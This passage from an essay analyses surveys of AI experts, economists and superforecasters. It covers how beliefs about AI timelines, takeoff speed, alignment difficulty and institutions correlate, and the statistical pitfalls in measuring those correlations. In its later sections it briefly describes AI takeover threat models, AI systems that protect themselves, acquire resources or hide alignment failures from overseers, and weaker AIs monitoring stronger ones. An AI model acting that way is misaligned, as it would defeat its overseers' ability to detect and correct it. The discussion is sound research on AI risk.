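The forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress, 40% and 10%, are each 15 percentage points from their average of 25%. Multiplying 0.15 by the gap of 5.36 gives 0.80 points of growth, and squaring that gives a variance of 0.65 from disagreement about pace. For disagreement about effects, the two forecasters are 2 points apart if progress is rapid, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64, and 0.4 points apart otherwise, which gives 0.04. Weighting these variances by the average probability of each scenario gives 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.

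Disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the total variance of 6.05, disagreement about effects makes up 3%, and the forecasters' own uncertainty makes up the rest. Cunningham would therefore be right in this example, but the real economists' forecasts gave the opposite result.

| Share of total variance, economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 56.7% |
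| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists disagreed about pace. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But this hardly affected their growth forecasts, because they didn't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. The shares in the table imply that average growth in 2030 differed by only about one percentage point between the rapid scenario and the rest. Disagreement about pace therefore moved the forecasts by less than 0.1 percentage points, while disagreement about effects moved them by about 0.6.

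So the result depends on how large people think the effects would be. Some of the literature discusses AI raising growth to around 30% a year. If the economists had expected that from rapid progress, the same differences in probability would have moved their forecasts by more than 2 percentage points. People who expect explosive growth might therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress.

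The paper's summary that economists disagree mainly about the effects of "highly capable" AI also has a problem. Of the 16.1% listed in the table as disagreement about effects, 10.5 points come from the slow and moderate scenarios and only 5.6 from the rapid one. The rapid scenario's share is small partly because economists thought rapid progress was unlikely, and they do disagree more about growth in that scenario than in the others. Still, much of the 16.1% could be ordinary disagreement about the US economy, such as the effects of demographics.

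Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about pace, because people who disagree about which is likelier will give different forecasts for the combination. This probably matters little for growth, since the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues also worry that two people could imagine quite different AI when they read the rapid scenario. But respondents' written explanations suggest that most who departed from the description did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

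### Expecting rapid progress and expecting large effects

The variance shares show what people disagree about, but not whether those who expect rapid progress also expect it to have large effects. To test this, Karger and colleagues compared respondents who gave rapid progress an above-median probability with everyone else. If the two beliefs went together, the first group should also have expected rapid progress to have larger effects.

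People who thought rapid AI progress was likelier mostly didn't expect it to have larger economic effects. Economists in that group forecast 3.3% growth in 2030 if rapid progress happened, compared with 3.5% among other economists. For 2050 they forecast more growth than the other economists, 4.0% against 3.3%, but among AI experts, superforecasters and the public, the people who thought rapid progress was likelier forecast less growth from it. In all four groups, they also expected it to leave more people in the labor force in 2050 than others did. The differences are small compared with the spread of answers, so they are weak evidence of a reversed package and better evidence that there isn't a strong package of the usual kind. One possible explanation is that people who find a scenario likely imagine a milder version of it.

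Forecasters who expected higher growth under rapid AI progress also tended to expect lower labor force participation. Economists who forecast growth of at least 5% in 2030 had a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050, compared with 58% for the other economists. The gap was larger among superforecasters, at 30% and 59%, though only ten were in the high-growth group. This link could be entirely reasonable, since AI that replaces many workers could both raise output and reduce the number of people with jobs.

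### A panel that answers every month

The richest source of data is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. Each month the institute asks for forecasts that can later be checked, such as the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030. On many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess, and they explain their reasoning in writing.

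Across the questions with ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. A typical LEAP expert's uncertainty about their own forecast is therefore about as large as their distance from the average forecast. For example, if one expert thinks AI will assist 10% of work hours and another thinks 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance within each forecast is 100. Each forecast is also 10 points from the average of 20%, so the variance between them is 100 as well.

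Disagreement is a much larger share here than in the economists' forecasts of growth for 2030, where it was only about 16%. The type of question may explain this. Economists have decades of growth figures to start from, and the survey displayed them prominently. Nobody has a comparable record for the share of drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs. The top quarter of LEAP's experts said that share would be at least 50% by 2040, and the bottom quarter said less than 10%.

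In February 2026, LEAP's panel also answered a shortened version of the economic survey. The median LEAP expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the original expert sample, yet Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two panels' economic forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because the panels had different mixes of professions and LEAP's answers came later on average. But the result fits the other evidence that people can change their minds about the pace of AI progress without changing their economic forecasts.

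The 51% figure doesn't show whether beliefs come in packages, because it would be the same whether the experts formed two tight camps or each had a unique mix of high and low forecasts. To tell these apart, researchers need to check whether experts who give unusually high forecasts on one question also do so on others. The differences between professions, which turned out to be small, don't settle this either.

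When the LEAP team launched the panel, it said it planned to use clustering algorithms to look for "schools of thought", groups of people who give similar forecasts across many questions. The team doesn't seem to have published that analysis as of early December 2026.

Comparing each panelist's answers across surveys would be valuable because the panel has now answered questions on several of the main points of disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May, by which time experts expected AI to have a greater impact than they had the previous summer. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers answers from May and June, when experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Because the panelists answered these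 questions weeks apart, they had less opportunity to adjust one answer to fit another than they would have had in a single sitting.

For many of the risk questions, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts under particular scenarios for AI progress. These forecasts could help separate two possible reasons for a correlation between expecting rapid progress and expecting harm. People may believe that rapid progress would increase the danger. Those who expect rapid progress may also be more pessimistic than others about every scenario, including the slow one. Only the second pattern would suggest that the two views are linked by something other than a belief that faster progress is more dangerous.

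### Takeoff and institutions

There is much less data on takeoff. The closest data comes from LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* presents forecasts about the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. These forecasts would be a good measure of one important reason for expecting a fast takeoff, but there is no figure for how they relate to the same people's views on alignment or risk.

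There is even less evidence on trust in institutions. Karger and colleagues asked how likely the United States was to adopt each of six economic policies by the end of 2026. Economists' median answers ranged from less than 1% for a universal basic income to 15% for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Someone who gives a low probability doubts that Congress will act quickly, but may still think institutions could cope with AI in the long run.

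In their written explanations, many respondents in every group said rapid progress would eventually make such policies more likely. This differs from the familiar package, in which people who expect fast progress also expect governments to fall behind. But some economists doubted that labor policies could keep up with rapid automation, so the same person might expect governments to do more and still fail.

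The safety leaders' answers are similarly ambiguous. The areas they most wanted to expand were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. A person might choose these areas because institutions seem to be doing badly or because institutions still seem open to persuasion.

None of these surveys gives a correlation between clear measures of any two of the four cruxes (timelines, takeoff, alignment difficulty and institutions). The closest available figures involve overall risk, preferences about when to build AGI, or economic forecasts.

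| Pair of beliefs | Measured relationship | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AGI year and overall risk | r = −0.25 | 59 safety leaders |
| Expected AGI year and funding for work on misaligned takeover | No coefficient; people with earlier dates wanted more | 59 safety leaders |
| Knowing "instrumental convergence" and calling risks overstated | r = −0.23 | 111 AI experts (Field) |
| Linked beliefs in the "tool" and "agent" network | At least 0.25 for each link shown | 111 AI experts (Field) |
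| AI moral status and other beliefs about AI | Minimal | 111 AI experts (Field) |
| Wanting AGI soon and trusting the off switch | No coefficient; mean agreement 3.4 for "soon", 1.8 for "never" | 111 AI experts (Field) |
| Probability of rapid progress and growth in 2030 if it happens | No coefficient; medians 3.3% (above-median probability) and 3.5% (others) | 66 economists (Karger and colleagues) |
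| Growth in 2030 and labor force participation in 2050, under rapid progress | No coefficient; participation 46.6% (high growth) and 58% (others) | 59 economists (Karger and colleagues) |
| Timeline and takeoff | No figure found | |
| Timeline and alignment difficulty | No clear measure found | |
| Takeoff and alignment difficulty | No figure found | |
| Trust in institutions and any other crux | No figure found | |

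## Checking whether a measured correlation is real

The correlation of −0.25 between expected AGI year and risk among 59 safety leaders is the closest that table comes to a link between two cruxes. It could be due to chance in who filled in the survey. The true link could also be stronger than measured, because everyone at the summit had fairly similar timelines. Both doubts apply to any correlation of this kind, and simple arithmetic shows how much each one matters.

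### Sample size

A different 59 people from the same community would have produced a different correlation. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the one in the sample. Correlations can't go beyond −1 or +1, which makes their errors lopsided, so the usual method first converts r to a stretched scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = −0.25, z is ½ ln(0.75 / 1.25), or −0.255. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which for 59 people is 1/√56, or 0.134. Extending 1.96 standard errors on each side of z gives an interval from −0.517 to +0.007. This converts back to correlations from about −0.48 to +0.01.

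So the survey is compatible with both a fairly strong link and no link. The interval's width matters more than whether it includes zero, since with 62 people the same correlation would have given an interval that just excluded zero. With 339 people, the size of LEAP's expert panel, the interval would run from −0.35 to −0.15.

In a small sample, one person can also noticeably change the correlation. The published quartiles suggest that the standard deviation of the leaders' AGI dates was about four years, which would put the latest date, 2045, 2.7 standard deviations after the average. If the person who gave that date also gave the lowest risk estimate (5%, which is 1.2 standard deviations below average), they would contribute −2.7 × 1.2 / 59, or about −0.055, which is over a fifth of the correlation. Recalculating the correlation with each person left out in turn would show whether any one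 person had that much influence.

Reporting only the strongest correlations from a small sample also tends to exaggerate them. Field's network shows only correlations of at least 0.25. If the true correlation between two statements were 0.20, the correlation measured in a sample of 111 people would reach that threshold about 29% of the time, and in those cases it would average 0.31. Some of the weaker links in the network are probably exaggerated in this way.

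### Mixing communities

In the first section, pooling two invented camps of equal size gave a correlation of 0.36 between beliefs that were unrelated inside each camp. If the worried camp made up only a tenth of the sample, the correlation would be 0.17, even though the beliefs within each camp were the same. A pooled correlation therefore depends partly on how much of the sample comes from each camp.

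We can roughly estimate how much correlation the differences between professions would produce on their own in Field's survey. Safety researchers disagreed far more than academics and people in industry did with both "catastrophic risks are overstated" and "we can always turn off AIs". If the two answers were unrelated within each profession, the differences between the three groups' averages, weighted by each group's share of the sample, would give a covariance of 0.25. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations (1.19 × 1.32) gives a correlation of 0.16.

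That could account for a large part of a correlation of 0.25 or more, but not all of it. This effect comes almost entirely from about seven safety researchers, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that funded the survey, so a longer or shorter list of fellows would have changed the result. Calculating the correlation among the academics alone would avoid this problem, and they make up about two-thirds of the sample, which is probably enough to try it.

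### Who joins and who replies

Selection can create a correlation even in a single community. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, half believe advanced AI will come soon, half believe alignment is hard, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Then 25 people hold both beliefs, 25 hold only the first, 25 hold only the second, and 25 hold neither. Either belief is a reason to work on AI safety, so 75 people join the field and the 25 with neither belief stay out.

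Among those 75 members, two-thirds hold each belief and one-third hold both. If the beliefs were still unrelated, four-ninths would hold both. The covariance is therefore −1/9, and dividing it by the variance of each belief, 2/9, gives a correlation of −0.5. The correlation is negative because people with neither belief aren't members, so every member who doesn't expect AI soon thinks alignment is hard. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It lowers the measured correlation, so a survey of safety researchers could find a weak link between two worries that go together strongly in the wider population.

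Differences in who replies to a survey can have the opposite effect. About 90% of the people Field emailed didn't respond. Among the same 100 people, those who hold both beliefs or neither might be twice as likely to reply as those who hold only one, perhaps because they feel more strongly. They would then make up two-thirds of the replies, and the correlation would be 0.33. Half of the respondents would still hold each belief, so the survey's headline percentages would be correct.

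This limits what we can conclude from the best defense of a survey with a low response rate. The research group AI Impacts runs the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023, 15% of the researchers it contacted took part. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* (2025) that non-response didn't inflate the survey's median risk estimate of at least 5%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

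These are good reasons to trust the median but weaker reasons to trust a correlation, which could be distorted if people with particular combinations of views were more likely to reply. We know little about whether they were. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link for explaining why, but only 12 used it. Two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have.

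Expert samples also tend to contain a narrow range of views, which shrinks correlations. Half of the safety leaders' AGI dates were within a five-year span. Suppose timelines vary twice as much in the wider field, but each additional year until AGI lowers risk estimates by the same amount as among the leaders. Timelines would then contribute 0.50 standard deviations of the leaders' risk estimates instead of 0.25, and everything else would still contribute 0.97. The correlation would be −0.50/√(0.50² + 0.97²), or −0.46.

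This correction can easily go too far. Among the leaders, each additional year until expected AGI is associated with a risk estimate about 1.5 percentage points lower. If that trend continued from the average estimate of 34% for AGI in 2034, the estimate would reach zero for AGI in 2057, but many people who expect AGI after that still see some risk.

### Wording

Questions that seem nearly equivalent can get very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Jobs are largely made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap is still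 a reason to be careful with survey answers. AI Impacts ran a newer edition in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

The same survey's risk questions have a similar problem. The median answer was 5% for the general question but 10% for the one limited to human inability to control AI, even though a narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered each question, and answers bunch at round numbers, so a small difference in opinion between the groups can double the median. The means were closer, at 16% and 19%, but the narrower question still had the higher one.

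An even larger effect appeared in a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that respondents gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as lightning strikes. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%.

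Wording that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount doesn't change a correlation, because r depends only on how far people are from the average. Wording that affects some people more than others can distort it. For its timeline questions, AI Impacts gives some respondents a year and asks for a probability, and gives others a probability and asks for a year. Each person gets the same format throughout. Suppose one format makes people's answers a standard deviation later on two questions that are otherwise unrelated. If half of the sample gets each format, the two questions will have a correlation of 0.20 in the combined sample. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the correlation separately for each format.

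A respondent's "timeline" may also partly reflect the analyst's choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that AI Impacts' respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to fit a continuous curve to them. If someone gives a 20% chance within 40 years, the year when their probability reaches 50% depends heavily on which curve the analyst chooses.

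Wording also affects who answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume someone would eventually build machines that outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

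Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a fair reason to ask, but if people who reject the premise leave, the survey misses views that might not fit either of the usual packages. AI Impacts says that about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and that many of them probably leave before reaching the page that mentions extinction.

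### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, but not 55%.

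*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their overall probability for that outcome should therefore be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

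The actual question was about the share of panelists. If the person expects about 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, the average, weighted by the probability of each case, is 35%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalizes squared errors. Under a rule that penalizes absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%. The same belief can therefore produce answers of 23%, 36%, 35% or 20%.

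The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking the question this way, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts. It also argued that the error didn't affect the main findings. titotal accepted that both points had some merit but would have asked for the probability as well. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody knows how many panelists answered it as written.

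For correlations, the misreading matters more than the misreporting. If everyone had converted their beliefs into vote shares in the same way, the conversion would have preserved the order and relative spacing of their answers, and any correlation with other beliefs. But if some panelists gave a probability and others gave a vote share, the mixture would usually weaken a correlation. With the numbers above, an answer of 27% could come from a panelist who gives rapid progress a 27% chance and reported that probability, or from one who gives it about a 10% chance and reported a vote share.

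Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and Bouchard worried that such an ambitious starting point would pull their forecasts upward. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The software part no longer looks ambitious, since AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

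The objection still matters for measuring how beliefs cluster, because a scale with no low end groups people who expect stagnation with people who expect steady progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for timelines to a "rapid AI progress" scenario, which gives people who think it is a long way off a wider range of answers.

### Overlapping questions and noisy answers

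Two questions can correlate because one partly contains the other, as p(doom) contains alignment difficulty in the first section's example. Suppose people calculate p(doom) by multiplying the chance that alignment fails by the chance that institutions then fail to contain the damage. Each person puts each chance at either 20% or 80%, and all four combinations are equally common, so the two judgements are unrelated. p(doom) is then 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%, and its correlation with the judgement about alignment is 0.65.

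Similar phrasing can also make answers correlate, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In Field's network, agreeing is the relaxed answer to all three "tool" statements and the worried answer to both "agent" statements.

A habit of agreeing with statements can make a single scale of opinion look like two separate world views. Suppose a single attitude, from relaxed to worried, produces correlations of 0.3 between statements worded in the same direction and −0.3 between statements worded in opposite directions. If the habit of agreeing accounts for 10% of the variation in each answer, the correlations become 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37 and 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 = −0.17. A network with a threshold of 0.25 would then keep the links within each group of statements and drop the links between the groups. Nobody has shown that this happened in Field's survey, but rewording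 half of the statements in the opposite direction would test it.

Noise has the reverse effect. Many people have never worked out a probability of catastrophe, and might answer 10% one week and 25% the next. The reliability of a question is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions, assuming their real opinions haven't changed. If the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other, then:

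measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first question × reliability of the second)

If both questions have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation is half the true one. The safety leaders' −0.25 would then correspond to a true correlation of −0.5. But the correction also doubles the width of the confidence interval, which would run from about −0.96 to +0.01, so it doesn't strengthen the evidence for a link.

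Nobody has published a reliability figure for the main questions about AI risk. AI Impacts could estimate one from data it already has, because nearly all of its respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction.

### A checklist for claims that beliefs cluster

- Is there a correlation across individuals, or only a comparison of group averages? With 100 people, a correlation of 0.25 is uncertain by nearly 0.2 in either direction.
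- How many pairs of beliefs did the researchers test, and did they report all of them?
- Does the correlation hold within a single profession or community?
- Did people join the sample because of the beliefs in question, and were those with mixed views less likely to reply?
- Did the sample include people with long timelines and people who see almost no risk?
- Does the result survive a change of wording, and does the report describe the question that respondents actually saw?
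- Could a sensible person give any combination of answers? If not, some of the correlation comes from what the questions mean.
- Would the same people give similar answers a month later? If not, a weak correlation may be hiding a stronger one.

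## How much correlation the logic of the questions warrants

A correlation that passes every check on that list may still be reasonable. If early AI would be more dangerous, people who expect it early should be more worried. The next step is to estimate how much correlation is warranted.

### What makes two questions orthogonal

In American politics, a person's view on abortion helps predict their view on gun control, which has led philosophers to try to define when questions are unrelated. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, calls questions orthogonal when a position on one doesn't commit you to any particular position on the others. Michael Huemer calls two beliefs unrelated if the truth of either one would not be evidence for or against the other.

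In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden finds a problem with each. Someone can favor government-funded health care and oppose government-funded education without contradiction, so the two questions are orthogonal by Joshi's definition, even though a person who supports one has an obvious reason to lean towards supporting the other. Nearly every pair of AI cruxes would also count as orthogonal by that definition. For example, a person can consistently expect AGI in 2028 and a slow takeoff.

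Huemer's definition has the opposite problem, because when beliefs cluster, the truth of one can become evidence for the other. Suppose most people who expect AGI soon also think alignment is hard, and AGI then arrives in 2028. Those people were right about the timing, which is some reason to trust them about alignment. Huemer's definition would then count the two beliefs as related, even if the arrival date had no direct bearing on alignment.

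Hedden fixes the problem by setting aside evidence about who believes what. Two beliefs are orthogonal if they are probabilistically independent given only the first-order evidence, which is the evidence that bears directly on the questions. Independence means that learning one belief is true wouldn't change the probability of the other, or P(A | B) = P(A). For example, timelines and alignment are orthogonal if learning for certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, without learning who predicted it, shouldn't change your view of alignment.

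Hedden admits in a footnote that this definition needs a sharp line between first-order evidence and evidence about who believes what. He and Kevin Dorst have argued elsewhere against drawing such a line. The line is blurry for AI, since most people know about alignment experiments only from researchers' reports, and how much they trust a report depends partly on who wrote it. The definition still works as a rough guide.

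### Timelines and risk

The usual argument for linking AI timelines to risk is that a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that by a later date society would have more money, researchers and scientific knowledge to devote to the problem.

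Forethought also gives the best argument on the other side, which is that today's way of building AI may be unusually safe. Developers first train models on human writing, so the models learn a great deal about human values before developers train them to act on those values. An AI that learned from scratch to win games like StarCraft would have no such head start. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from today's methods, while a later AGI might come from less safe ones. Forethought still thinks the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if AGI comes later.

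The safety leaders answered a question about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, which gives them another reason to worry about delay. McAleese distinguishes step risks, which come all at once when someone builds a superintelligence, from state risks, which build up every year. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, compared with the one point that McAleese thinks a year of alignment research removes. Forethought is more concerned about engineered pandemics and war between great powers in the years before superintelligence. Someone who thinks these risks are high, and expects an aligned superintelligence to end them, could consistently believe that building it later is more dangerous.

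### Timelines and takeoff

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions. In some runs, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes less than 70% as long as the one before, counting only improvements in the AI's judgement about what research to do. This happens in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those where superhuman coding arrives in 2027. One reason is that some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after superhuman coding arrives. The team also built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research judgement, so the result partly reflects that assumption.

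Forethought argues more generally that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will arrive later and progress beyond it will also be slower. But *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that obstacles such as compute shortages might take effect only after AGI. Someone who expects that should predict early AGI followed by a slow takeoff.

The strongest reason to expect a reversed link is spare computing power. The longer it takes to discover how to build AGI, the more chips the world will have when someone does, and the developer could put them all to work at once. For this reason, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects that takeoff would be extremely fast on longer timelines. He adds that the first successful methods will probably waste a lot of computing power, so making them more efficient could bring rapid gains. In *Planning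 for AGI and Beyond*, Altman uses the same idea to argue that short timelines with a slow takeoff are the "safest quadrant". Kokotajlo wants the Senate to restrain OpenAI's research and Altman runs the company, so people in different camps accept this argument.

How we measure takeoff can also reverse the link. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff* measures it from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Its best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training that earlier AI. If the gap is wider but AGI itself needs the same amount, the earlier AI arrives sooner and has longer to help with research, so AGI also comes sooner, but takeoff lasts longer.

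### Takeoff and alignment difficulty

A fast takeoff would make it harder to align AI in time. Forethought explains that the most promising safeguards use weaker AIs that people already trust to monitor stronger AIs, help train them and protect critical systems from attack. This works best if each AI is only a little more capable than the one checking it. Altman also thinks a slower takeoff would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

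But the time available is different from the difficulty of the problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives six reasons to think alignment is hard, and at least four of them don't depend on speed:

- An AI can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are.
- Almost any open-ended goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
- People can't state exactly what they value, so developers have to use imperfect substitutes.
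- Training may produce different goals from the ones the developers specified.

All of these could be true even if takeoff lasted thirty years, so someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard has no particular reason to expect a fast takeoff.

Competition between companies could link the questions of takeoff speed and alignment. *Non-Loss of Control AGI-Related Catastrophes Are Out of Control Too* puts competitive pressure at the start of a chain that runs through takeoff speed to alignment, although the order makes little difference to its final estimates. Companies in a race have reason both to improve AI as fast as they can and to skimp on safety. A person who expects an intense race can therefore reasonably expect a fast takeoff and poorly aligned AI, without thinking that alignment is an especially hard technical problem.

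### Alignment difficulty and institutions

Two cruxes in the debate are whether training can give an AI the intended goals and whether governments can respond well to a new danger. They are about as close to independent as any pair in the debate, because the first is a question about machine learning and the second is about politics, where the evidence comes from cases like arms control and pandemics.

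Views on how hard alignment is and views on institutions become linked if the question is whether institutions will succeed, instead of how competent they are. McAleese notes that a company has to solve two problems to build an aligned superintelligence, but only one to build a misaligned one. In a race, a company that skips alignment gets a head start, which is bigger the harder alignment is. The same government would therefore have a harder job if alignment were more difficult.

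On the other hand, institutions might respond better to difficulties they can see. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for the sources of their disagreement. The skeptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their views after real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. If officials are similar, visible alignment failures could lead to earlier regulation, but the kind Kokotajlo fears, which AI systems manage to hide, would not.

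Institutional success is more firmly linked to takeoff speed. Forethought argues that a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more chance to use AI in responding. It expects this to matter most for dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. In OpenAI's copy of his essay, Altman writes that society may need a slowdown to adapt, even if alignment doesn't require one.

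The risk of extreme power concentration may not steadily rise or fall as timelines lengthen. One of Forethought's two sets of estimates gives a 24% chance that fewer than 20 people will end up controlling almost all of the world's resources if AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027. The chance is 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. All three figures assume that AI itself doesn't take over. A coup in the United States is more likely if automation comes early, while China is more likely to lead if it comes later. With a pattern like this, the correlation between people's timelines and their estimates of the risk could be near zero even if everyone understood the pattern perfectly.

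### Capability and economic effects

Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the link between AI capability and economic growth changes when AI can do every task. Suppose a product requires ten tasks that take people equally long, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. People can then spend all their time on the tenth, so output rises tenfold, but it can't rise further until they get faster at that task. If AI takes over the tenth task too, adding chips and robots is enough to raise output, and Growiec and Prettner think growth could then approach 20–30% a year.

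They assume that energy and other hardware won't limit growth, which a skeptic could reasonably dispute. Slow adoption could also weaken the link. Astral Codex Ten expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy, so the economic effects could lag well behind capability.

The correlation we should expect also depends on which growth forecast we use. Someone who thinks rapid AI progress is likely should usually forecast more growth overall. But a forecast of growth *if* rapid progress happens already assumes the progress, so the probability of rapid progress has no direct bearing on that forecast. Karger and colleagues found that economists who thought rapid progress was more likely didn't expect more growth from it in 2030, which is roughly what good reasoning would produce.

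### One belief behind several answers

Even when two questions have no direct link, a third belief can rightly affect both. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project largely agreed that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. Yet at the end of the project, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the concerned group.

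A major difference between the concerned group and the skeptics was how long they thought AI would take to far exceed human ability. Asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450.

Someone who thinks human experts are already close to the limit of what any mind can do should expect that takeoff will be limited, that people will probably still be able to check AI's work, and that governments will face fairly familiar problems. Someone who thinks the limit is far above us should lean the other way on all three. One reason to take the second view seriously, from Astral Codex Ten, is that chess and Go programs needed only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

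Joshi describes an engineer who plans a moon landing using the wrong figure for the moon's gravity, 2.62 m/s² instead of 1.62. Many of the engineer's calculations will be wrong, all for the same reason, so the errors don't need separate explanations.

The first section's invented table, with a correlation of 0.36, could describe people who differ in such a belief. The worried half would think AI can far exceed people, and the relaxed half would not. If 80% and 20% are reasonable answers given those starting points, the entire correlation is warranted. One test is whether the correlation disappears among people who agree about how far AI can exceed us, as it should. If it doesn't, they must have some other reason for linking the answers.

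Joshi also warns against assuming that a shared principle settles several questions. The principle that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people seems to support a higher minimum wage, but someone who accepts the principle and thinks minimum wages destroy jobs should oppose the increase. Similarly, the belief that AI can far exceed human abilities doesn't settle whether alignment is hard. Greater ability might make AI impossible to supervise, or better at understanding what people want.

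Correlations also get weaker along a chain. Suppose timelines correlate at 0.3 with takeoff, and takeoff correlates at 0.5 with risk. If nothing else connects timelines and risk, their correlation should be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

### A benchmark for timelines and risk

The safety leaders' correlation of −0.25 between AGI date and risk is the obvious one to compare with a benchmark. Let T be a person's probability that AGI comes early, a the risk if it does, and b the risk if it doesn't. The person's overall risk estimate should be:

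R = T·a + (1 − T)·b

Suppose a is 30% and b is 15%. Someone who gives early AGI a 60% chance should then estimate a risk of 24%, and someone who gives it a 20% chance should estimate 18%. A 40-point disagreement about timelines changes the risk estimate by only 6 points.

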